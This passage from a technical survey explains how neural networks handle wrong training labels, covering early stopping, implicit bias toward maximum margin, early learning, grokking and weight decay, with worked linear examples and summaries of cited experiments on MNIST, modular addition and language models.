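The same work identifies kernels for which full training is the best choice. It uses a data model from *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026), in which each label either follows a shared linear rule or is a coin flip. In high dimensions, a kernel on such data splits into a part of strength μ₁², which learns the rule, and a part of strength μ⋆², which makes each input similar only to itself. The second part acts as the private slots. Early stopping helps only if μ₁/μ⋆ is above a threshold. That threshold depends solely on the share of coin-flip labels and is about 1.03 when the share is 10%.

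Below the threshold, the error keeps falling until the student fits every label, but the private part absorbs too much of the intent. Exactly at the threshold, the interpolating student outperforms every other kernel in the family at every stopping time. Above it, the built-in penalty is too weak. A ridge penalty of the right size can make up the difference exactly, but early stopping cannot do so exactly. It is still unknown why deep networks would learn features with a suitable balance.

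### Classification and the maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss instead of the squared error. With labels of +1 and −1, an example's margin is its label times the model's score, so a positive margin means the model fits the label. The loss on that example is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once every training example has a positive margin, gradient descent can always lower the loss by scaling up the weights, so they grow without limit, although only their direction affects which class the model picks.

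*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given size. The result covers separable data, meaning that some linear model gets every training label right. With more weights than examples, such a model almost always exists, even if some labels are wrong.

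The reason lies in the gradient. Late in training, each example contributes to it in proportion to about e^(−margin), so an example with a margin of 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with a margin of 20. As the weights grow, only the examples with the smallest margins still count, and the weights become a combination of those few. The maximum-margin classifier has exactly this form. It solves the problem

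minimize the sum of squared weights, subject to label × score ≥ 1 for every training example

Each label, right or wrong, is therefore a constraint on the solution. Deleting a correct label far from the boundary between the classes would not change the solution, because its constraint is met by more than the required amount. A wrong label's constraint is usually only just met, because its input lies among inputs of the opposite class and the boundary has to shift to fit it. Vardi notes that standard theory explains the success of maximum-margin classifiers by their large margins, but wrong labels can make even the largest possible margin small.

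The damage can still be minor if there are enough weak directions. In the example with 100 inputs and private slots, all 100 constraints hold with equality, and the maximum-margin classifier is the minimum-norm interpolator. Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is also extremely slow. For almost all datasets, the distance to it shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about halves it.

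Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared this limit with stopping early in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They assumed Gaussian inputs and random labels, where the probability of +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−score)) for some true set of weights. The intended label is then always the more likely one, and mistakes are most common near the boundary. For every problem of this kind, gradient descent stopped at the right time learns the true probabilities as the number of examples grows. If there are at least as many dimensions as examples and training never stops, the growing weights push every predicted probability toward 0 or 1. The loss on new inputs becomes infinite because some of those near-certain predictions are wrong.

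Linear classifiers that fit every label can still do poorly when judged only by how often they misclassify, ignoring confidence. For a class of problems in which the true weights involve few directions, every such classifier has an error rate above the minimum by at least a constant times 1/√(ln n), where n is the number of examples. Halving that bound requires raising n to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. With early stopping, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the target error shrinks. However, the proof chooses the stopping time using the true weights, which developers don't know, so it shows what a well-tuned stopping time can achieve but not how to find one.

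### Why benign overfitting needs random mistakes

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the mistakes average to zero at each input. If they follow a linear pattern instead, the theorem still holds, but the target becomes the best linear fit to the labels as given. Overfitting is then benign in the sense that the student learns to closely match the way the supervisor labels, including the mistakes. Wu and colleagues note that their bound on the logistic loss also holds without the assumption about how the labels arise, but it then compares the student with the weights that best predict those labels.

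*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a guarantee that allows mistakes of any pattern. It removes the optimizer's bias by drawing a network at random from all those of a given size that fit the training labels. If a much smaller network can express the intent, the random one still tends to predict well, because the small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways. Some of the preference for simple functions therefore comes from the network's structure. If an adversary alters a share ε of the labels, the guaranteed error rate is of order Wε, where W is the network's width. That is more than ε, the supervisor's own error rate, so the guarantee doesn't show that the student improves on its supervisor.

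A change to the example with 100 inputs shows what goes wrong. Suppose the inputs are film reviews, with +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and a second shared number is 1 if the review contains the word "pleasant" and 0 if it doesn't. Ten of the training reviews contain the word. All ten are negative, but the supervisor labels them positive. As before, 10 of the 100 labels are wrong and the student fits all 100. The minimum-norm interpolator now puts a weight of 0.81 on the first number and 0.90 on the second, because fitting ten similar mistakes with one shared weight gives a smaller norm than fitting them with ten private weights. For a new negative review that contains "pleasant", the student predicts about +0.1 instead of −1, so it gets every such review wrong.

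## Whether neural networks fit correct labels first

When label errors are random, deep networks usually fit the correct labels first, and early stopping depends on this order. For a while, the networks predict the correct label even for mislabeled training examples. This phase is called early learning.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured it on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They changed between 20% and 80% of the labels to a random wrong digit, then trained a network with two hidden layers for 200 epochs (passes through the data).

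| Wrong labels | Mislabeled images for which the network predicts the true digit, epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy, epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. The network started to memorize the wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12 and had memorized half of them by about epoch 20.

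### How correct labels add up

A classifier with several classes usually turns its scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The cross-entropy loss on an example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the given label. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, explain early learning with the gradient of this loss. In a linear classifier with n examples, the gradient for the weights of class c is

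(1/n) × the sum over examples of (p_c − y_c) × input

Here p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 if the given label is c and 0 otherwise. Each example pushes the weights along its own input with a strength equal to the gap between prediction and label. In a deep network, the gap multiplies the gradient of the network's scores instead of the input.

Suppose a supervisor labels 100 examples from two classes and gets 20 of them wrong at random. Each input has a part shared with its class and a random part of its own. Before training, the network gives both classes a probability of 0.5, so every example pushes with strength 0.5. In the shared direction, the 80 correct labels push toward the intended classification with a total strength of 40, and the 20 wrong labels push the other way with a total strength of 10. The random parts point in unrelated directions, so the pushes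 along them hardly add up, and the network mostly learns the shared part at first.

Later, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on every example, so a correct label pushes with strength 0.2 and a wrong one with strength 0.8. In the shared direction, the 80 correct labels and 20 wrong ones cancel, since 80 × 0.2 and 20 × 0.8 both equal 16. The network can still lower the loss by using the random part of each input, where a wrong label pushes four times as hard as a correct one, so from then on it mostly memorizes the wrong labels.

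Liu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier goes through these phases when the inputs form two clusters and have slightly fewer dimensions than there are examples. At first, the gradient points toward the correct boundary, and the classifier predicts the true class for more of the mislabeled examples. Meanwhile, correctly labeled examples contribute less and less to the gradient and mislabeled ones contribute more, until the classifier memorizes every wrong label. Liu and colleagues observed the same phases in a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped.

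*Coherent Gradients* (2020) proposes that the total gradient is strongest in the directions where the gradients of individual examples agree. Some later measurements fit this account. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) estimated how many directions the gradients of individual examples spread over in the last layer of image classifiers. The number peaked at about 29 with clean labels and 97 with 60% wrong labels, and it fell once the network had fitted the wrong labels. When they used the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, about 94 of the 100 examples that added most to the spread at its peak were mislabeled. Some human labeling mistakes therefore also produce scattered gradients, although the top 100 may not be typical.

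*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) compared the total size of the gradients from mislabeled and correctly labeled examples over the whole of training on CIFAR-10. The mislabeled examples contributed only slightly less, even when just 1% of the labels were wrong. The example with 100 inputs suggests that this is because the two groups' gradients have equal total size at the point where they cancel, whatever the share of wrong labels. With 1% wrong, each of the 99 correct labels contributes a gradient of size 0.01, and the wrong one contributes 0.99.

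### A guarantee for clustered inputs

In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) prove that early learning occurs in networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the inputs form K clusters, with each input within a distance ε₀ of its cluster's center. All inputs in a cluster have the same intended class. Each class is represented by a number between −1 and 1, and the numbers for different classes are at least δ apart. The supervisor may mislabel up to a fraction ρ of the inputs in each cluster, in any pattern.

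The network starts from random weights and trains its hidden layer by gradient descent on the squared error. If the clusters are tight enough, the hidden layer is wide enough and

ρ ≤ δ/8

then, with high probability, the network gets every input right after

T = c × ‖C‖²/λ(C)

steps. "Right" means that its output is closer to the number for the intended class than to any other, and this includes the mislabeled training examples. C is the table of cluster centers, ‖C‖ is its largest singular value, λ(C) measures how well the network can tell the centers apart, and c is a constant. If the centers are easy to tell apart, T is at most proportional to the number of clusters, however many examples there are.

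Suppose the correct label for ten nearly identical inputs is +1, but the supervisor labels two of them −1. The labels average 0.6, with each correct label 0.4 above the average and each wrong one 1.6 below it. All ten examples contribute to learning the average, so the network learns it quickly. To fit the deviations from the average, it has to tell nearly identical inputs apart, which takes much longer. If training stops in between, the network outputs about 0.6 for all ten inputs, which is closer to +1 than to −1.

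The same spectral filter applies here, with the neural tangent kernel in place of the dot products between inputs. The cluster averages lie in the kernel's strong directions, and the deviations from those averages lie in the weak ones. Li and colleagues found a similar split in a real network applied to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles. Only 10 to 20 of the singular values (the square roots of the kernel's eigenvalues) exceeded a tenth of the largest.

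A second theorem gives a lower bound on how far the weights must move to fit a wrong label. If two inputs are within ε₀ of each other but their labels are at least δ apart, the weights must move at least on the order of δ/ε₀ from their starting point to fit both. Up to the stopping time T, they move at most about √(K/λ(C)), plus a term that shrinks as ε₀ does. In tight clusters ε₀ is small, so the weights don't move far enough to memorize the wrong labels.

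With two classes at −1 and 1, δ is 2, so the theorem allows a quarter of the labels in each cluster to be wrong. With ten evenly spaced classes, it allows less than 3%. The limit is strict partly because the classes lie on a single line. Changing a share ρ of a cluster's labels from −1 to 1 moves their average by 2ρ, and that shift must stay below half the gap between neighboring classes.

In practice, networks can tolerate far more wrong labels. Li and colleagues redrew half of the MNIST training labels at random from the ten digits, which made about 45% of them wrong. A four-layer network with early stopping still predicted the true digit for nearly all the training images, in effect correcting the supervisor's labels. After 200 epochs, the same kind of network fitted nearly all the labels it was given and predicted the true digits much less accurately.

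The theorem is also restricted to weights close to their starting point, where the network's features barely change. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a similar result without that restriction, for a two-layer convolutional network. Each input has one patch that shows the class and one patch of random noise. The network first fits every correct label and predicts the true class for every mislabeled example. Later it uses the noise patches to memorize a fixed share of the wrong labels. The proof requires more than half of the labels in each class to be correct.

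### The correct label has to be the most common one

The guarantee of Li and colleagues applies only when correct labels are the majority in every cluster, not just overall. Suppose the supervisor mislabels six of the ten inputs in a cluster whose intended label is +1, so that the average label is −0.2. A network that stops training early then predicts −1 for all ten, including the four that the supervisor labeled correctly. Its error rate in that cluster is 100%, compared with 60% for a network trained until it fits every label.

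A supervisor that is right 95% of the time can still have clusters like this. If it labels film reviews by the word "pleasant", the negative reviews that contain that word could form one. The pine trees in CIFAR-100, whose most common human label was wrong, could form another.

With more than two classes, a network can learn the correct label even when most labels are wrong. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration on MNIST. They trained a small convolutional network on labels that they had changed to a random wrong digit with a fixed probability. The test error was 1.01% with correct labels, 2.29% with half of the labels wrong and 8.23% with 80% wrong, which is about a tenth of the error rate in the labels themselves. Even at 80%, the correct digit was the most common label, at 20% compared with about 9% for each wrong digit. Guan and colleagues therefore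 limit their conclusion to labels whose errors are random.

Baygorrea and Gomes also tried less favorable mistakes. In one set of runs, every wrong label was the next digit up, so a mislabeled 3 always became a 4. With 40% of labels wrong, the network predicted the assigned wrong label for 21% of the mislabeled images after one epoch, compared with 0.8% for random mistakes at the same rate. It made the same error almost as often on correctly labeled images, which suggests that it had hardly memorized anything by then and was learning the labeling error as if it were part of the task.

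In another set, every label was wrong, with the nine wrong digits equally common. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned not to predict the true digit.

### Wrong labels first in modular addition

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a task in which networks fit random wrong labels before correct ones. The task is addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. Liu and Lu changed a share of the labels to random wrong numbers, trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and kept another 30% for testing.

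They used full-batch training, in which every step uses all the training examples. In the first couple of hundred steps, accuracy on the wrong labels rose ahead of accuracy on the correct ones. The lead was modest, but it appeared in small and large networks and with all four optimizers they tried (AdamW, Adam, Muon and SGD). It was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

Modular addition lacks the clusters that the earlier results rely on. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 is close to 6. Two pairs that differ in only one number always have different correct labels. An untrained network treats pairs with the same answer, such as (3, 4) and (5, 2), as unrelated.

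Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Why Do You Grok?* that this makes the task hard early in training, while the network still behaves like a kernel model with fixed features. In that phase, the network can fit the training labels, but it cannot learn the rule unless it is trained on at least a constant fraction of all possible pairs. Liu and Lu's networks were trained on half of the pairs, so the theorem doesn't strictly rule out early generalization, but the networks still memorized the training labels long before they did well on new pairs.

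If the network has to memorize correct labels one by one too, they lose their head start. This doesn't yet explain why the wrong labels come first. Liu and Lu explain their lead by how much one training step lowers the loss on each group. If g_c is the summed gradient of the correctly labeled examples and g_w that of the mislabeled ones, a small step lowers the loss per mislabeled example in proportion to

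g_w · (g_c + g_w) / number of mislabeled examples

A matching formula holds for the correctly labeled examples. In their measurements, g_c and g_w pointed in partly opposite directions. The step still lowered the loss on both groups, and lowered it more per example on the mislabeled group. They attribute this to the small size of the mislabeled group. But size cannot be the whole reason, because if all examples had gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, the loss on every example would fall at the same rate, regardless of its group.

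*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include Liu and Lu, points to coincidences between labels. Two correctly labeled pairs with the same first number never have the same label, so they cannot reinforce each other's association between that number and an answer. A random wrong label can match the label of another pair with the same first number, and both examples then push the same weights in the same direction.

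When half of all pairs are in the training set, a wrong label matches, on average, the label of one other example with the same first or second number. For a correct label, the average equals the share of wrong labels, so it is 0.1 if 10% are wrong. This difference may also be why the wrong labels had a larger lead when there were fewer of them. The principle of coherent gradients holds here as it does for images, but in this task the early agreement favors the wrong labels.

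### The first steps on MNIST

To test whether the effect depends on arithmetic, Liu and Lu trained a three-layer network on MNIST with full batches, so each epoch was a single step.

| Wrong labels | Epoch | Accuracy on wrong labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10.87% | 2.86% |
| 5% | 2 | 6.47% | 46.29% |
| 20% | 1 | 10.75% | 2.89% |
| 20% | 2 | 5.71% | 48.09% |

After the first step, the network fits the wrong labels better than the correct ones, but after the second it fits them much worse. Liu and Lu caution that the result doesn't mean wrong labels are easier to learn in the end.

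Even the wrong labels' lead after the first step is weak evidence that the network fitted any of them. A network that picks the true digit for 2.86% of images picks one of the nine wrong digits for the other 97.14%. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over those nine digits, the network will match about 10.8% of them by chance, which is almost exactly what Liu and Lu observed. The 2.86% is unusual because guessing would get 10%, but the network had begun to learn the true digits one step later.

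Most developers train with small batches, which may also reduce the effect. Liu and Lu argue that the push toward a particular wrong label then changes from batch to batch, so the early lead should weaken or disappear. Baygorrea and Gomes used batches of 256 images. When no more than 80% of the labels were wrong, their networks' agreement with the random wrong labels was close to chance after the first epoch (about 235 steps).

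### Where early stopping fails

The results on modular addition weaken the case for early stopping more than those on MNIST do. Liu and Lu's networks quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, both right and wrong, but their test accuracy improved substantially only much later, a delay known as grokking. A network stopped early has memorized part of its training set but learned little of the rule, so no early stopping time yields a network that has learned the rule without fitting wrong labels.

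Held-back labels would not help a developer choose a better time to stop training. Performance on them would improve little for a long stretch, so a developer who follows the usual practice would stop before the network learns the rule. The network needs longer training here, and Wang and colleagues show that the strength of weight decay then determines whether it continues to fit the wrong labels.

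Early stopping remains a reasonable remedy for random label errors in tasks like digit recognition, where inputs with the same intended label already have similar representations in the network when training starts. They may not if the intended labels follow an abstract rule that the network has to learn new features to express.

### Recovering the rule after training

Training a network to the end does not necessarily erase the rule its labels were meant to teach. In a network that has learned modular addition, each hidden unit has two sets of input weights, one for each number being added. Each set rises and falls in a wave as the number goes from 0 to 112. The unit's output weights form a wave of the same frequency, whose phase is the sum of the phases of the two input waves.

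Liu and Lu used this structure to separate the rule from the memorized labels. For each hidden unit, they found the strongest frequency in the output weights and deleted all other frequencies from the unit's input and output weights. In large enough networks trained with 80% wrong labels, the filtered version reached near-perfect test accuracy. The deleted part, run as its own network, still fitted many of the wrong labels but did poorly on new pairs. The full network had therefore learned the rule, but the memorized labels hid it in the output.

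A network can learn addition from such labels because the wrong ones don't consistently follow another rule. Addition fits 20% of the labels, while a rule such as "add the numbers, then add one more" fits about 0.7%.

The filter also worked on a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, but the effect was smaller. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the transformer's output layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8%.

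Liu and Lu could design this filter only because they knew that the rule was periodic. They also tried a method that doesn't require knowing this. It ranks hidden units by the largest contribution each can make to the output and removes the weakest. This method helped much less, even though they used correctly labeled validation pairs to decide how many units to keep. The rule seems to be spread over many units that also store memorized labels.

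For images, a more general method can recover some of what the developer intended. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on partly random labels until most of them had fitted nearly every label. For each class, they then found the directions in which one hidden layer's activity varied across the training images with that label. They assigned each new image to the class whose directions were closest to the image's own activity in that layer. Although this classifier relied on the same corrupted labels, it was more accurate on test images than the network's own output in all but one setting. In the best case for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was more than double the network's. These comparisons use whichever layer works best, and a developer would probably need some correctly labeled images to find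 it.

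## Weight decay and the cost of storing exceptions

Weight decay can help even in modular addition, where early stopping fails because the network learns the rule last. Its effect at the end of training depends on how large the weights have to be to fit the examples, not on how soon gradient descent finds them. The network can use the same weights for all the examples a rule covers, but it needs separate weights to fit a mistake that follows no pattern.

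### One shared weight and a hundred private ones

Suppose a linear student trains on 100 film reviews. Multiplying a negative review's features and label by −1 doesn't change what a linear model learns from it, so we can write the intended label as +1 for every review. As in the earlier example with private slots, each review has one shared feature and one private feature, but now both have the value 1. The supervisor gets 10 labels wrong at random, so those labels are −1. The student minimizes

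sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

(In this section, λ is the strength of the penalty and not an eigenvalue.) If s is the shared weight, the best private weight for a review with label y is (y − s)/(1 + λ). At the minimum, the shared weight equals the sum of all the private weights. The labels add up to 80, so s = (80 − 100s)/(1 + λ), which gives

s = 80/(101 + λ)

| | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
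|---|---|---|
| Shared weight | 0.784 | 0.777 |
| Private weight of a mislabeled review | −0.892 | −0.592 |
| Prediction for a mislabeled training review | −0.108 | +0.184 |
| Prediction for a correctly labeled training review | +0.892 | +0.851 |
| Prediction for a new review | +0.784 | +0.777 |

The student memorizes the mistakes when λ = 1, predicting the wrong sign for the mislabeled reviews, and corrects them when λ = 2. The switch happens at λ = 101/79 (about 1.28). The student gets new reviews right at both values.

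Doubling λ cuts each mistake's private weight by a third but the shared weight by only 1%. At λ = 1, the squared shared weight is 0.62, and it is included in the penalty once for all 100 reviews. Each mistake's private weight adds another 0.80, so the ten mistakes together add about 8.

In terms of the ridge filter, the average label lies in a strong direction, with eigenvalue 101, and the deviations from it lie in weak directions, with eigenvalue 1. A stronger penalty therefore mainly shrinks the deviations. The calculation depends on the mistakes having nothing in common. If they did, a single weight could store all of them.

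### Grokking and circuit efficiency

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described grokking in small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition. The late improvement on new inputs is puzzling because the training loss is already close to zero by then.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking in terms of the size of the weights. In the paper, a circuit is a mechanism inside the network that computes an answer. One circuit memorizes the training examples, and another computes the rule. A circuit is more efficient if it produces a higher score for the right answer from weights of the same total size.

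With the cross-entropy loss, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, while weight decay shrinks them. When the two balance, the more efficient circuit ends up stronger. The network learns the memorizing circuit first because that takes less time. Once the rule circuit has formed, training can lower both the loss and the penalty by strengthening the rule circuit and weakening the memorizing one. In a small simulation of two such circuits, the test loss never fell if the rule circuit was the less efficient one. If both circuits were equally quick to learn, the test loss fell immediately.

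The theory predicts that memorizing a larger training set requires larger weights, but that applying the rule does not. To isolate memorization, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on completely random labels. These networks needed larger weights to reach a given score when there were more examples. For networks that had learned modular addition, the weights needed did not depend on the size of the training set.

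There should therefore be a critical number of examples above which the rule needs a smaller sum of squared weights than storing the examples individually. In the review example, that number is 100 if all n labels are correct and the shared feature has the value 0.1 instead of 1. Fitting the labels with the rule alone takes a shared weight of 10, which adds 100 to the sum of squared weights, while fitting them with private weights alone adds n. The ridge solution uses both, and the rule's share of each prediction is n/100 times the private share, whatever the value of λ.

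Varma and colleagues tested for such a threshold by taking networks that had already learned modular addition and continuing to train them on only part of the data. Below a certain number of examples, the networks went back to memorizing, and their test accuracy fell to nearly zero. They call this ungrokking. As the theory predicted, the threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay. Near the threshold, a few networks settled at intermediate accuracies, such as 83%.

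Grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly, so weight decay does not fully explain it. Varma and colleagues suspect that the implicit bias of gradient descent also favors the efficient circuit, adding to the effect of weight decay.

### Modular addition with 35% wrong labels

The strength of weight decay matters more when some labels are wrong. Either a rule or memorization can fit the correct labels, but only memorization can fit random wrong ones. The training loss rises when the model no longer fits a wrong label, so weight decay prevents this memorization only if it is strong enough to outweigh that increase.

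Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of weight decay in *To Grok or Not to Grok*. They trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 97, using half of all possible pairs and replacing 35% of the training labels with random numbers. Each network had 500 hidden units that squared their inputs. They used AdamW to minimize the squared error.

| Weight decay | Name of the phase | Wrong training labels | Accuracy on new pairs |
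|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coexistence | Network fits nearly all of them | Near 100% |
| 5 | Partial inversion | Network fits some and gives the true sum for the rest | Near 100% |
| 15 | Full inversion | Network gives the true sum | Near 100% |
| 20 | Forgetting | Network ends up guessing | No better than guessing |

"Inversion" means that accuracy is higher on new pairs than on the training labels. In full inversion, training accuracy is about 65% because the network's outputs differ from the supervisor's labels wherever those labels are wrong. With enough regularization, the network first fits the training labels and learns the rule, and then training accuracy drops suddenly from 100% to about 65% as it unlearns the wrong labels.

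Doshi and colleagues also looked for the hidden units that stored the wrong labels. Units that compute the rule have periodic weights, so the researchers scored each unit by how close its weights were to a single wave. In networks trained without weight decay, the units split into a periodic group and a non-periodic group. Deleting units one at a time, starting with the least periodic, lowered accuracy on the wrong labels but left it high on correct labels and new pairs. Deleting the most periodic units first destroyed the network's ability to apply the rule, but the network still fitted the wrong labels.

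As the decay got stronger, fewer units memorized and more computed the rule. In full inversion, almost no memorizing units were left. The network's scores for a mislabeled pair showed the same shift. The given label and the true sum stood out from the other answers. Without decay, the given label scored higher than the true sum, but with a decay of 15 it scored far lower.

Other ways of limiting memorization also worked in these networks. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had much the same effect as weight decay. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output, left the memorizing units in place but reduced their output.

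Weight decay helps only if the network can learn the rule from its training data. With very little training data or very many wrong labels, the networks memorized everything and learned no rule. Stronger decay reduced the amount of data they needed to learn it.

The collapse at a decay of 20 happened late. The network first learned the rule without fitting the wrong labels, as it did at 15, but its weights kept shrinking toward zero until its accuracy fell to chance. Doshi and colleagues saw this only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam and with certain activation functions, such as squaring. Their rough explanation is that the gradient holding the rule in place weakens as the weights shrink. With ReLU units or the cross-entropy loss, they did not see a network learn the rule and then lose it. But with cross-entropy, decay removed the mistakes only within a narrow range of strengths, and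 above that range the network learned neither the labels nor the rule.

Decay also made one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks ignore wrong sums, and made a four-layer network ignore wrong labels on MNIST digits. Liu and Lu found that under stronger decay, a network had to be larger to fit every wrong label.

### What decay means in AdamW

A weight decay of 15 can't be compared with the 0.1 that is common for large language models without also considering the learning rate. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. Doshi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, so a decay of 15 removed 15% of each weight at every step, and the gradient had to restore it. Language models train with much smaller learning rates, and their weights usually shrink by a tiny fraction of a percent per step.

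Loshchilov and Hutter proposed AdamW to correct the way Adam handles a squared penalty. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of that gradient. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too. For example, if two weights both equal 1, their typical gradients are 100 and 1, and the penalty's gradient is 0.1 for each, then with a learning rate of η the penalty shrinks the first weight by only 0.001η per step and the second by about 0.1η.

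AdamW rescales only the gradient of the loss and applies the shrinkage separately:

new weight = old weight − η × (average gradient / typical gradient size) − η × λ × old weight

Both weights now shrink by 0.1η if λ = 0.1. But the result is no longer the minimum of the loss plus one fixed squared penalty. A weight stops moving when its rescaled gradient balances λ times the weight. A squared penalty would produce roughly the same balance if its strength were λ times the weight's typical gradient size, which differs between weights and changes during training. The ridge calculation therefore doesn't apply exactly to AdamW. In the modular addition experiments, which used AdamW, decay still removed memorized labels first, so the general effect doesn't depend on an exact squared penalty.

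### Large language models

In large language models, weight decay's penalty on storing exceptions matters most when the model sees the same labels many times. In pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next piece of text, developers often use each document only once. Memorizing a mistake in a document doesn't lower the loss later if the model never sees that document again, so weight decay has less memorization to remove.

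*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) concludes from research published in 2024 and 2025 that weight decay in single-pass pretraining mainly affects stability and convergence. One reason is that Adam rescales its steps to a similar size whether the weights are large or small. Decay keeps the weights small, so each step changes them by a larger proportion, much as a higher learning rate would.

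*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares single-pass and repeated training in standard billion-parameter models, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On 96 billion tokens without repetition, the models did not benefit from weight decay and learned faster without it. On one billion tokens repeated 96 times, removing weight decay severely worsened both the loss on new text and the benchmark scores. The total amount of training was the same, so the repetition made the difference, as the exception-cost account predicts.

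Weight decay reduces memorization of individual examples even when training makes only a single pass over the data. Han and colleagues pretrained billion-parameter models with different strengths of decay and compared their loss on new text with their loss on the training text. The gap shrank steadily as decay got stronger.

This reduction may work through forgetting. Without new gradients, each AdamW step multiplies an earlier example's contribution to the weights by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and a weight decay λ of 0.1, about 10% of that contribution disappears after 1,000 steps and 95% after 30,000. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested whether models forget at this rate. They inserted benchmark questions into part of the training text of a 124-million-parameter model, some of them 144 times, and then continued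 training on other text. The model eventually did no better on those questions than on ones it had never seen.

Raising the weight decay made the model forget faster, and in every run it forgot faster than the formula predicts. But forgetting did not require decay, because later updates also overwrite earlier ones. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens in the later part of training, the model never completely forgot the questions. Bordt and colleagues studied benchmark questions, not wrong labels, but a mistake that occurs once in a long training run should fade similarly. A mistake the supervisor keeps making on similar inputs should persist, because each new instance adds to the same weights.

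Training on a supervisor's labels usually comes after pretraining and often involves several passes over a small dataset. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) tested two kinds of decay in this setting by fine-tuning BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, for 25 epochs on four text-classification tasks with up to 60% of the labels replaced at random. Both kinds of decay pulled the weights toward their pretrained values instead of zero, so they penalized only changes from the pretrained model.

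One penalty was ordinary weight decay, which penalizes squared weights. The other, called spectral weight decay, treats each layer's weights as a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. Ordinary decay multiplies every strength by the same factor, while spectral decay subtracts the same amount from each. If two strengths are 10 and 0.1, ordinary decay of 1% leaves 9.9 and 0.099, while subtracting 0.01 leaves 9.99 and 0.09. Subtraction therefore removes weak patterns much sooner, including any that store single exceptions.

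Spectral decay gave higher accuracy than the squared penalty on all four tasks and at every noise level, by up to 4.6 percentage points. On 3,000 MNIST images with 60% of the labels replaced, it outperformed the squared penalty by up to 17.8 points, and networks trained with it memorized fewer wrong labels. How much weight decay discourages a network from storing exceptions thus depends on the form of the penalty as well as its strength. Andriianov and colleagues compared the models only after a fixed number of epochs, so we can't tell from their results whether either penalty does better than early stopping.

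The strength of weight decay in pretraining may also affect how well a model later learns from labels. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their models on twelve tasks and generally got better results from those pretrained with more than the usual decay of 0.1. In one case, raising decay to 0.3 made the pretrained model slightly worse at predicting text but better after fine-tuning. They didn't test fine-tuning on wrong labels.

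### The loss of rare correct cases

The penalty in the review example applies to any exception, including a correct one. Suppose the ten reviews labeled −1 are sarcastic, and the supervisor labeled them correctly. The training data is the same as before, so the weights are too. With λ = 2, the student still predicts +0.184 for those ten reviews, which means the penalty now causes ten mistakes instead of correcting ten.

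Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, found that weight decay in language models affects rare tokens most. They trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, with many passes over the data. In one comparison, raising the weight decay from 0 to 1 increased the average training loss only from 0.051 to 0.068. When every distinct token counted equally, the loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163. Most distinct tokens are rare, so the second average shows an increase in their loss that the usual average obscures.

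Accuracy changed much less, falling from 98.80% to 98.71% with every distinct token counted equally, so the models mostly became less confident about rare tokens without getting them wrong. These figures come from the training text, so they measure how well the models stored rare cases, not how well they handled rare words in new text. Pinto and colleagues also cite earlier work in which strong decay caused image classifiers to neglect some classes.

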